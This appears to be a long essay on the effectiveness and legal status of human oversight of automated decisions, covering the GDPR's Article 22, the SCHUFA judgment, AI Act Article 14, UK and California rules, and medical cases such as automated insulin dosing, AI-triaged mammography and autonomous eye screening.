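Nadia's manager may have no use for a theory of the whole system and simply want to know whether Nadia can do her job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, address that question. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has:

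- **causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- **epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which risks exist and what would reduce them;
- **self-control:** they can decide on any available course of action and carry it out;
- **fitting intentions:** they want to do what the role requires.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They understand self-control as guidance control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, so both accounts draw on the same theory. They also use "effective oversight" and "meaningful oversight" as synonyms.

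Each condition can fail separately. A person whose stop button is not connected to anything has only a "pseudo-option" and lacks causal power. A supervisor of driverless vehicles lacks self-control if the work is too dull for anyone to keep their mind on it. A racist who oversees university admissions may have power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to overrule the software whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly.

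Some measures make one condition easier to meet and another harder. If Nadia had to justify her decisions, she might read the files more carefully. But if she had to write a report only when she overruled the software, she might confirm refusals she knew were wrong. Combining roles can also distort a person's intentions. A manager who must both hire the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness may be reluctant to invite people the software ranked low.

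*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to research on job design. It suggests that stimulating work with some autonomy can help people stay attentive. A satisfying job could also make good intentions more likely, though designers may be unable to stop someone who has bad intentions.

Some evidence suggests that people's own sense of responsibility follows a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. People can feel more or less responsible than they are, but these feelings still matter in practice because an overseer who feels that nothing depends on them has little reason to pay attention.

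### Where the two accounts disagree

| Case | Tracking and tracing | Effective oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia confirms without reading | Not under meaningful control in the insurance case; possibly so if the software handles such cases well and an informed manager answers for it | Not effective, however good the software is |
| Ivo foresaw the danger but is asleep | Meets both conditions | Nobody is overseeing the train |
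| Jonas's car alerts him too late | Not under meaningful control; responsibility may lead back to the engineers | Not effective, because Jonas had no time to understand the danger or prevent the crash |

The accounts largely agree about Jonas. Sterz and colleagues would not hold him responsible for failing to prevent the crash in those two seconds, and they accept that others may share responsibility if they had the necessary power, knowledge and self-control.

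They differ over Nadia because Sterz and colleagues assess the overseer, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess the whole arrangement. Nadia's work does not reduce any risk, but the arrangement might work well without her. If it does, the housing office could honestly claim that its decisions were under meaningful human control, but offering Nadia's signature as proof would be misleading.

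Sterz and colleagues' definition also has an awkward consequence in Nadia's case. Under it, a person is responsible only if they have sufficient knowledge, and Nadia did not know about the payout because she had not opened the letter. Taken literally, the definition lets her escape responsibility through her own carelessness. The tracing condition avoids this problem because it depends on whether she was in a position to understand. Sterz and colleagues could reply that Nadia was responsible for her earlier choice not to read the file, if she knew that she ought to read it and had the time.

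The sharpest disagreement is over Ivo. Sterz and colleagues define oversight as supervising a system and exclude engineering decisions from it, so his foresight does not count, however well it worked. This seems too strict for that night, when the train did what a careful attendant would have done. But Ivo's limits cover only what he thought of. If travellers start carrying bags with straps too thin for the sensor to detect, the train will keep leaving with straps caught in its doors until somebody notices.

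## When the law treats a decision as made by a person

When Nadia's office refuses someone a housing grant, some of that person's rights depend on whether the law counts Nadia's click as a human decision. The test under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is whether a person took part in the decision, while under the EU's AI Act of 2024 it is whether people can oversee the system effectively. An office can pass one test and fail the other. Nadia takes part in every refusal but does not oversee the system. The staff of a good control room could oversee a fleet of driverless trains without taking part in any decision to depart.

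### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

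The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by putting an employee at the end of the process and changing nothing else. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rules give companies a reason to advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent such avoidance in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and an outsider can rarely tell what an employee considered.

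### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) looked at the score instead of the employee. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse took no action, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

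The judges reasoned as follows:

1. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if that decision is based solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. "Decision" is a broad term. It can cover any measure that significantly affects someone, including the result of calculating their creditworthiness.
3. SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling.
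4. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks drew strongly on the score, and a low one led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the woman significantly.
5. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision.

The judges also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation of the scoring logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker. The bank would generally be unable to explain it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

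After this judgment, a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not by itself take the score outside Article 22. The employee's behaviour still matters as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score. The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. The same score could therefore be a decision when sent to one lender and only information when sent to another, and SCHUFA may not know which applies to a given customer.

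The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person concerned does not invoke it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

### Later rulings and a proposed amendment

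A later case concerned what information people can demand about automated decisions. In Austria, a woman referred to as CK was refused a mobile phone contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency claimed trade secrecy. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access and protecting trade*, the judges confirmed that she was entitled to all relevant information about the procedure and principles the agency had used to process her data. If a company believes that disclosure would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy.

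Regulators have begun to enforce the SCHUFA test. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on one complainant's score for automated decisions without that person's consent, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. Hamburg's authority issued a decision on the same principles that year.

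In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), which opposes the change, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company had built its business around it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change.

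The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). As of 24 November, talks could not start until the European Parliament had also adopted a position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the institutions agree on a text, Article 22 continues to apply as the CJEU interpreted it.

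### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include software that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, and most software that rates individuals' creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

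The system must also enable the people assigned to oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. If Nadia had this task at the housing office, each would have a practical side:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What Nadia would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | To know that it confuses insurance payouts with income, and to see patterns across claims |
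| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and perhaps reminders of past errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | To know what a score of 62 means and which facts produced it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to grant a claim that the software would refuse |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A means to halt the scoring if it goes wrong, and a way to decide claims without it |

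For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Without this requirement, a provider could supply good oversight tools to an organisation whose staff had no time to use them. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. The duty concerning automation bias is to enable overseers to remain aware of it, which does not guarantee that they will avoid it.

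Baum and Laux's view that an overseer, as such, stands outside the decision doesn't fully fit the Act's text. Article 14 mentions automation bias particularly for systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, so its drafters evidently had in mind people like Nadia as well as supervisors further up.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's proposed conditional delay and chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Both dates are now law. The AI part of the package was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

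### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Whoever assesses this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

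California's privacy agency defines human involvement in more detail in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. Technology falls under these rules if a business uses its output to make a significant decision, such as one about a loan, housing or a job, without human involvement. A human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

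| | When a person is sufficiently involved | What follows if nobody is |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | The decision is not based solely on automated processing, bearing in mind that an influential score may itself be the decision | A prohibition, with exceptions for contract, law and consent |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | The involvement is meaningful, judged partly by the role of profiling | Permission, with safeguards; stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records |
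| California | The reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Permission, with prior notice, access to information and a right to opt out that has exceptions |

The British safeguards require organisations to give people information about the decision and ways to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR requires similar safeguards when an exception applies. The main difference is that a British organisation generally needs no special justification for deciding without human involvement unless it uses sensitive data.

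### A hundred claims a day

Suppose Nadia's office now scores every claim for a housing grant. She decides 100 claims a day and may depart from the score. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 4.8 minutes for each claim.

Her permission to depart from the score doesn't settle the matter under any of these laws. For Article 22, a court that followed the SCHUFA judgment would look at what usually happens after a low score. Suppose 20 of the 100 claims score low. If Nadia refuses 19 of them and grants 79 of the 80 others, she follows the software in 98 cases, and a low score almost always leads to refusal. If she instead grants 10 of the 20 low-scoring claims and all the others, she still follows it in 90 cases, but a low score leads to refusal only half the time. An office that reported only its overall rate of agreement (98% or 90%) would hide most of this difference.

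Agreement can also make a person seem to rely on a model when they don't. DWP's employees do not see the model's score, so one who refused nearly all the flagged requests would agree with the model without relying on it. Nadia's office could find out how much she relies on the score by hiding it for a random sample of claims and comparing her decisions on those claims with her decisions on the rest.

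It is also uncertain whether a court would treat the office's score as the decision. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and the judges worried that a person might not be able to get information about the score from either. Nadia's office can hold both the score and the file, so that worry is weaker here. The judges' concern about evasion still applies, because the office could avoid Article 22 by treating its score as mere preparation for her signature. If a court did treat the score as the decision, the office would need a law that authorised the automated decision and set safeguards, because the exceptions for contract and consent are unlikely to cover a public grant.

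Under Article 14, how often Nadia departs from the software's output matters less than whether she could recognise a claim that called for it. She needs to know the software's weaknesses and have time in the 4.8 minutes to open the letters in the file. An office that trained her well but gave her too many claims would have a weak case for saying it had given her the support the Act requires.

British law would require a similar inquiry, but the consequences would be milder. If her involvement was not meaningful, the office could still continue as long as it provided the safeguards. The conditions would be stricter if claims contained health information, as claims for adapted housing often do.

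California's rules would not cover Nadia, because they bind businesses and not public offices, but they would cover a bank employee with the same workload. Being allowed to depart from the score meets only the last part of the Californian test. An employee who looked at the score and skipped the file would fail the part that requires analysing other relevant information.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

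The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that such rules can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. These policies allow governments to use algorithms in sensitive decisions on condition that people oversee them.
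2. The condition protects the public only if people can notice and correct the algorithms' mistakes.
3. The evidence suggests that people generally cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without making them safe.
5. When harm occurs, the agency and the vendor can point to the employee who had the last word.

Wilson and colleagues quote Green's complaint that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The argument depends most on its third step, which research on judges partly supports. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright,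 in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation for release without money bail for Black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white defendants.

These judges often overruled the tool, which would have given them a large causal share in Douer and Meyer's sense, but Albright's result suggests that some of their overrides added unfairness. A law that treated departures from the score as sufficient proof of human involvement would have rewarded those overrides.

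*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) describes a more encouraging example. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate, and since 2016 software has shown them a score for the risk to the child. A technical fault gave some reports the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the software should have shown and compared them with the ones staff saw. Staff changed their behaviour after the tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

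Besides seeing the score, the staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. Nadia can get similar information only by opening her files. The study measured error against the score that the software would have given without the fault, which is also only a prediction. It therefore shows that staff resisted faulty scores, but not that they were right about the children, or that they would have noticed a flaw in the model's design that also affected the corrected scores.

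This refutes the claim that people can never correct an algorithm, but Green's argument needs only the weaker claim that governments may not assume that they can, which still holds. He proposes that before submitting a plan to public review, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence, of the kind the Allegheny study provides, that the planned oversight works.

The fourth step is harder to test, because it depends on what governments would do without oversight rules. If they would drop the flawed software, the rules do harm by making it acceptable. If they would use it anyway with nobody checking, even a weak rule may prevent a few bad decisions. The objection applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because the Act also sets requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management, and treats human oversight partly as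 a defence against the risks that remain.

### What else a human reviewer is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that the law can give a person several jobs besides correcting errors. The person may be there to give reasons, treat the people affected with dignity, be answerable, slow a process down, or take over when the machine fails. Someone who doesn't improve average accuracy might still do one of these jobs well. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which job the person is there to do and provide what it requires, but they do not conclude that adding a person is always worthwhile.

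When Nadia confirms a refusal, she has 4.8 minutes and whatever is in the file. If the applicant appeals, she can explain to one of Nadia's colleagues that the money came from an insurance company. Green's findings mostly concern people who review scores as routine, so they are weaker evidence about people who hear a specific objection to a score. But an applicant who doesn't know why she was refused can't easily say in her appeal what was wrong.

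A reviewer also needs enough information and time to explain a decision and be accountable for it. If Nadia doesn't know how the software reached its score, she may sincerely give the applicant reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. And if she had no realistic chance to notice the mistake, holding her responsible for it makes her what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." Explanation and accountability are good reasons to keep human review even if it catches few errors, but they don't justify relying on a reviewer who lacks the information and time to provide them.

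### The person decided about

Most of these rules concern what the organisation and its employees must do. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that legal and technical work on oversight usually centres on the judge, doctor or caseworker and how well they use the software. Ji thinks it matters just as much whether the person subject to the judgement can understand, question and influence it.

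When Article 22 applies and an exception permits the automated decision, the refused applicant can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain significant decisions, even when a person made the final decision. The prohibition in Article 22 applies whether or not she complains, although in practice a regulator may hear of a violation only if somebody complains.

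Mainly, she lacks a say in whether the office scores her claim at all. California's right to opt out comes closest to providing one, but a business can often withhold it if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Consent gives people less control than it appears to when refusing means going without. If a landlord accepted only tenants who agreed to automated scoring, an applicant could refuse and look for another home. EU law requires consent to be freely given, so a court might reject such an arrangement, but the applicant would first need the means to bring a case.

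An applicant who appeals also has to accept what the score measures. Ji notes that software turns need into a predicted cost and merit into a number before anyone makes a final decision, and that remedies usually begin only after someone has set the target. The applicant can argue in her appeal that the office got her income wrong, but not that it should rank families by overcrowding instead. The public review that Green proposes would let people like her raise that objection, and point out that insurance payouts are not income, before the software refused anyone.

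## Human control in medicine

It seems reasonable that people should control a decision more closely when a mistake could kill, because a fatal overdose cannot be put right on appeal, as a wrongly refused housing grant can. Yang and colleagues' participants felt this way about household robots that handled medicine. However, many people with diabetes let software choose their insulin doses, even though a wrong dose can kill them, and in trials their glucose levels improved.

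Other medical software sorts breast X-rays for radiologists, or looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the eye without a clinician. Authority lies in different places in each case:

| | Insulin dosing | Sorting mammograms | Eye screening without a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim | The wearer and their doctor choose a glucose target within the maker's range | The screening service chooses the score that calls for a second radiologist | The manufacturer and the regulator settle how much disease counts |
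| Who approves the act | Nobody approves single adjustments, though the wearer may announce meals | At least one radiologist, for every woman | Nobody |
| Who can stop it | The wearer | The radiologist, who can disregard the software | The clinic, by not using it, or the patient, by seeing a specialist |
| Who answers for harm | It depends on whether the software, the equipment or the wearer failed | Normally the clinicians and their employer | The manufacturer, by contract |

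### Software that doses insulin

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none, so they have to take it every day. Too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much can leave someone confused or unconscious within hours. With manual dosing, patients check their glucose, estimate the carbohydrate in each meal, work out a dose and take it.

An automated insulin delivery system handles much of glucose control in a loop. A sensor worn on the body measures glucose, an algorithm compares the reading with a target and calculates how much insulin is needed, and a pump delivers it. The sensor then measures the effect, and the cycle repeats. Laesser, Piazza and colleagues (2024), in *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery*, tested an algorithm that adjusts the insulin every 8 to 12 minutes. The wearer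 cannot approve each adjustment, because there are 120 to 180 a day and many happen during sleep.

Meals are difficult for automated insulin delivery systems to handle. The body takes up injected insulin with a delay of 30 to 100 minutes, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, so software that waits for glucose to rise acts late. Most systems are therefore hybrids in which the software controls the insulin between meals and the user enters the grams of carbohydrate before eating.

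In *Six Months of Hybrid Closed-Loop Versus Manual Insulin Delivery*, a trial with 120 adults, people on a hybrid system spent more time in the target glucose range than people who chose their own insulin doses and tested their blood by fingerprick. Most trials define this range as 3.9 to 10.0 mmol of glucose per litre. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, which found that automation raised time in range by about 12 percentage points, or nearly three hours a day.

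The iLet "bionic pancreas" needs less input from its user. It starts from body weight alone, and the user announces each meal as "usual for me", "more" or "less". The software chooses every dose. Users can move the glucose target slightly up or down, but they cannot change a dose or order one through the device.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) assigned 219 people to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c, which reflects blood glucose over the previous two to three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the usual-treatment group. Time in range was 65% with the iLet and 54% without it.

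The evidence on dangerously low glucose is weaker. The iLet group had ten episodes so severe that the person needed someone else's help, and the comparison group had three. Because the groups differed in size, the fairer comparison is 17.7 against 10.8 episodes per 100 person-years. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.39), but 13 episodes are too few to rule out a real increase. The sensors did not show more time at very low glucose in the iLet group.

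In the comparison group, 30% used hybrid systems, so the group wasn't dosing entirely by hand. When Russell and colleagues left out everyone who had used a hybrid before the trial, the iLet's advantage in HbA1c grew from 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. Two authors worked for the iLet's maker and held shares in it.

Later trials have extended the result to other patients. Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, studied 319 adults with type 2 diabetes, the more common form. Their time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it. One person, in the automated group, had severe low blood sugar. *Efficacy and safety of automated insulin delivery in children aged 2–6 years* (2026) reports that children had better time in range and HbA1c when a pump ran automatically than when adults managed it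 by hand. It reports no cases of severe low blood sugar. The pumps' manufacturers funded both trials.

### How much to say about a meal

The iLet trial changed both the device and the user's task, so it can't show whether entering carbohydrate in grams matters. Testing that requires keeping the device the same and changing only what people enter. Laesser and colleagues did this with young people who tapped one of four meal sizes for three months and counted grams for another three. MedTech Dive reports a similar trial of another pump, the MiniMed 780G. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues had half of their participants stop announcing meals altogether (*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, 2026).

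| Trial | Less detailed entry | More detailed entry | Time in range, less v more detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laesser and colleagues, 43 people aged 12 to 20 | One of four meal sizes | Grams of carbohydrate | 69.9% v 70.7% |
| MiniMed 780G, 34 people aged 12 to 18 | One of three fixed amounts | Grams of carbohydrate | 73.5% v 80.3% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, 73 adults | Nothing | Meals announced | 66% v 69% |

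The detail may have added so little in the first trial because the participants were bad at estimating carbohydrates. When Laesser and colleagues showed them pictures of 16 dishes, their estimates were off by 23 grams on average, about half the carbohydrate on the plate. Letting people enter exact numbers gives them finer control only if they know those numbers.

With the MiniMed, by contrast, participants using fixed amounts spent about 1.6 fewer hours a day in range, so accurate counting may still be worthwhile with some algorithms. Wilkinson and colleagues found no clear difference, but their interval for time in range without announcements runs from 6.2 percentage points lower to 1.7 higher. A drop of 6.2 points would be about an hour and a half a day.

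People can now buy an insulin delivery system that needs no meal entries. The CamAPS FX app has a fully automatic mode, which users switch on themselves, and it received European certification in January 2026, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source systems that allow even more choice, because a user can count carbohydrates at lunch, enter a rough estimate at dinner and announce no meals the next day.

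### What is left to the wearer

Lal and colleagues point out that a wearer who doesn't have to enter meals still has to deal with exercise, changes in the body's response to insulin, and broken equipment. In the iLet trial, staff recorded 214 episodes of high glucose in the iLet group, nearly all because the tubing that carries insulin into the body had failed. They recorded two in the comparison group, but the protocol didn't call for reports of failed tubing there. The software can order a dose but can't make sure it arrives, so the researchers gave iLet users blood meters and instructions for spotting such failures.

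The device could also run without its sensor, by continuing the background dose it had already learned and using any fingerprick readings the user entered. In the median case, the iLet delivered insulin automatically for 96% of the time and had sensor data for 89%, so it spent very roughly 7% of the trial running without sensor data. The good average results therefore include time spent in this fallback mode.

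Its algorithm also had a maximum dose. Two children's glucose stayed high for long periods although the device was giving them the maximum, and they received prescriptions for extra long-acting insulin. A maximum dose protects against an overdose, but somebody has to notice when it is too low for a patient.

Switching back to manual control carries its own risk. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 people on dialysis had blood glucose in the target range 53% of the time with fully automatic dosing and 38% with their usual treatment. One episode of severe low blood glucose occurred during the automatic period, while the algorithm wasn't running. A single episode proves little, but it fits Bainbridge's argument about operators who suddenly have to take over.

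If responsibility should not exceed authority, as Flemisch and colleagues want, then iLet users cannot fairly be held responsible for insulin doses they had no power to change. They can still be held responsible for ignoring a blocked-tubing alarm if they had been taught what it meant.

### Sorting mammograms

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each examination. In one group of the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

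No woman in either group got her result from software alone. In the AI group, the software determined how many people looked at each woman's images. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work, which implies that nearly nine in ten examinations in that group had only one reader.

The final results are in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial had randomly assigned 105,934 women, and its main measure was interval cancers, those that screening fails to detect and that come to light before the next round or within two years:

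| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and they narrowly succeeded. They counted 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. Lund University announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the statistics do not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

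The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening but only 0.2 fewer in the following two years, so most of the additional cancers would apparently not have been diagnosed in that time without AI. Finding them early may save lives, and the panel thinks the extra cancers, which were mostly small and invasive, suggest a real benefit. But some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and two years is too short to tell.

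Even so, removing a second human reader from most examinations did not make screening measurably worse, and may have made it better. The trial did not test screening without any radiologist.

### When the software misleads the radiologist

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with what they believed was an AI's advice. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and some were wrong. A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. In half of the 20 cases the AI raised a false alarm. The last two columns count how often readers rated those false-alarm scans as normal:

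| Readers' experience | Mammograms classified correctly, AI right | Mammograms classified correctly, AI wrong | False-alarm scans rated normal, no AI | False-alarm scans rated normal, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Great | 82% | 46% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The mammogram figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, so part of each gap reflects the help from right suggestions. The aneurysm experiment isolates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the same people read the same scans with and without them. It only partly replicates the mammogram experiment, because it had three readers at each level of experience and involved a different organ. Novices were the easiest to mislead in both experiments, but the results for experts differed. Experts resisted the false alarms on the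 brain scans but misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

These findings don't contradict MASAI. The experiments measure what happens after the software makes an error, while the trial measures the net effect of using the software when errors occur at their actual rate. Radiologists could repeat most of the software's mistakes and still find more cancers overall, as long as those mistakes were rare.

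A software update can change which patients get a second reader even if the screening service keeps the same threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the rest, about one in eight of those cancers with the older version and one in fifteen with the newer.

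### Screening eyes without a clinician

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Regular screening prevents most of the resulting sight loss, but there are too few eye specialists, and many patients never go to one. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI that works without a clinician's interpretation. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether they show more than mild disease. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* stresses that the result is a referral to a specialist, not a final diagnosis.

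The FDA relied on a trial of 900 people in primary care, which Abràmoff and colleagues report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The trial compared the software's results with grades that specialists at an independent reading centre gave to more detailed images of the same eyes. The researchers decided in advance that the software had to detect more than 85% of the patients with disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and correctly cleared 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate begins at 81.8%, so the true rate may be below the required 85%.

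At these rates, if 1,000 people came for screening and 238 had the disease, as in the trial, the software would refer about 208 of them and miss 30. It would also refer about 71 healthy people. A specialist would soon correct the mistake for the healthy people, but the patients it missed would go home with the same reassurance as anyone else who wasn't referred.

The measured performance of such a system also depends on the reference standard. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that a later system detected disease in 97.3% of affected eyes by one standard and 79.6% by a stricter one.

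For many patients, the fair comparison is between autonomous screening and no examination. In a randomised trial with young people, autonomous screening raised the share who completed their eye check to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. Even if it misses one case in eight, screening that patients complete will find more disease than a more accurate test they don't take.

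The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. This makes the party with the relevant ability responsible. Staff in a general clinic can't judge a retinal photograph, and would otherwise be blamed for errors they couldn't catch, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". The contract helps the 30 missed patients only if somebody discovers the error, and by then they may have lost some of their sight.

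### When people can leave the details to a machine

A high-stakes decision doesn't always need a person to approve every step. A wrong insulin dose can do serious harm within hours, yet people do well when software chooses the doses, because several things limit the harm. The sensor shows the effect of a dose while there is still time to reduce the next one. Most adjustments are small, and the algorithm has a limit on how much insulin it can deliver. The trial included the fallback for a lost sensor. The wearer can often feel that something is wrong, and can take the pump off and go back to injections.

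These protections depend on one another. Nobody can remove insulin once it is in the body, so fast feedback would be of little use if the software gave a whole day's insulin at once. A dose limit does not help when the tubing is blocked, which a person has to detect with a blood glucose meter.

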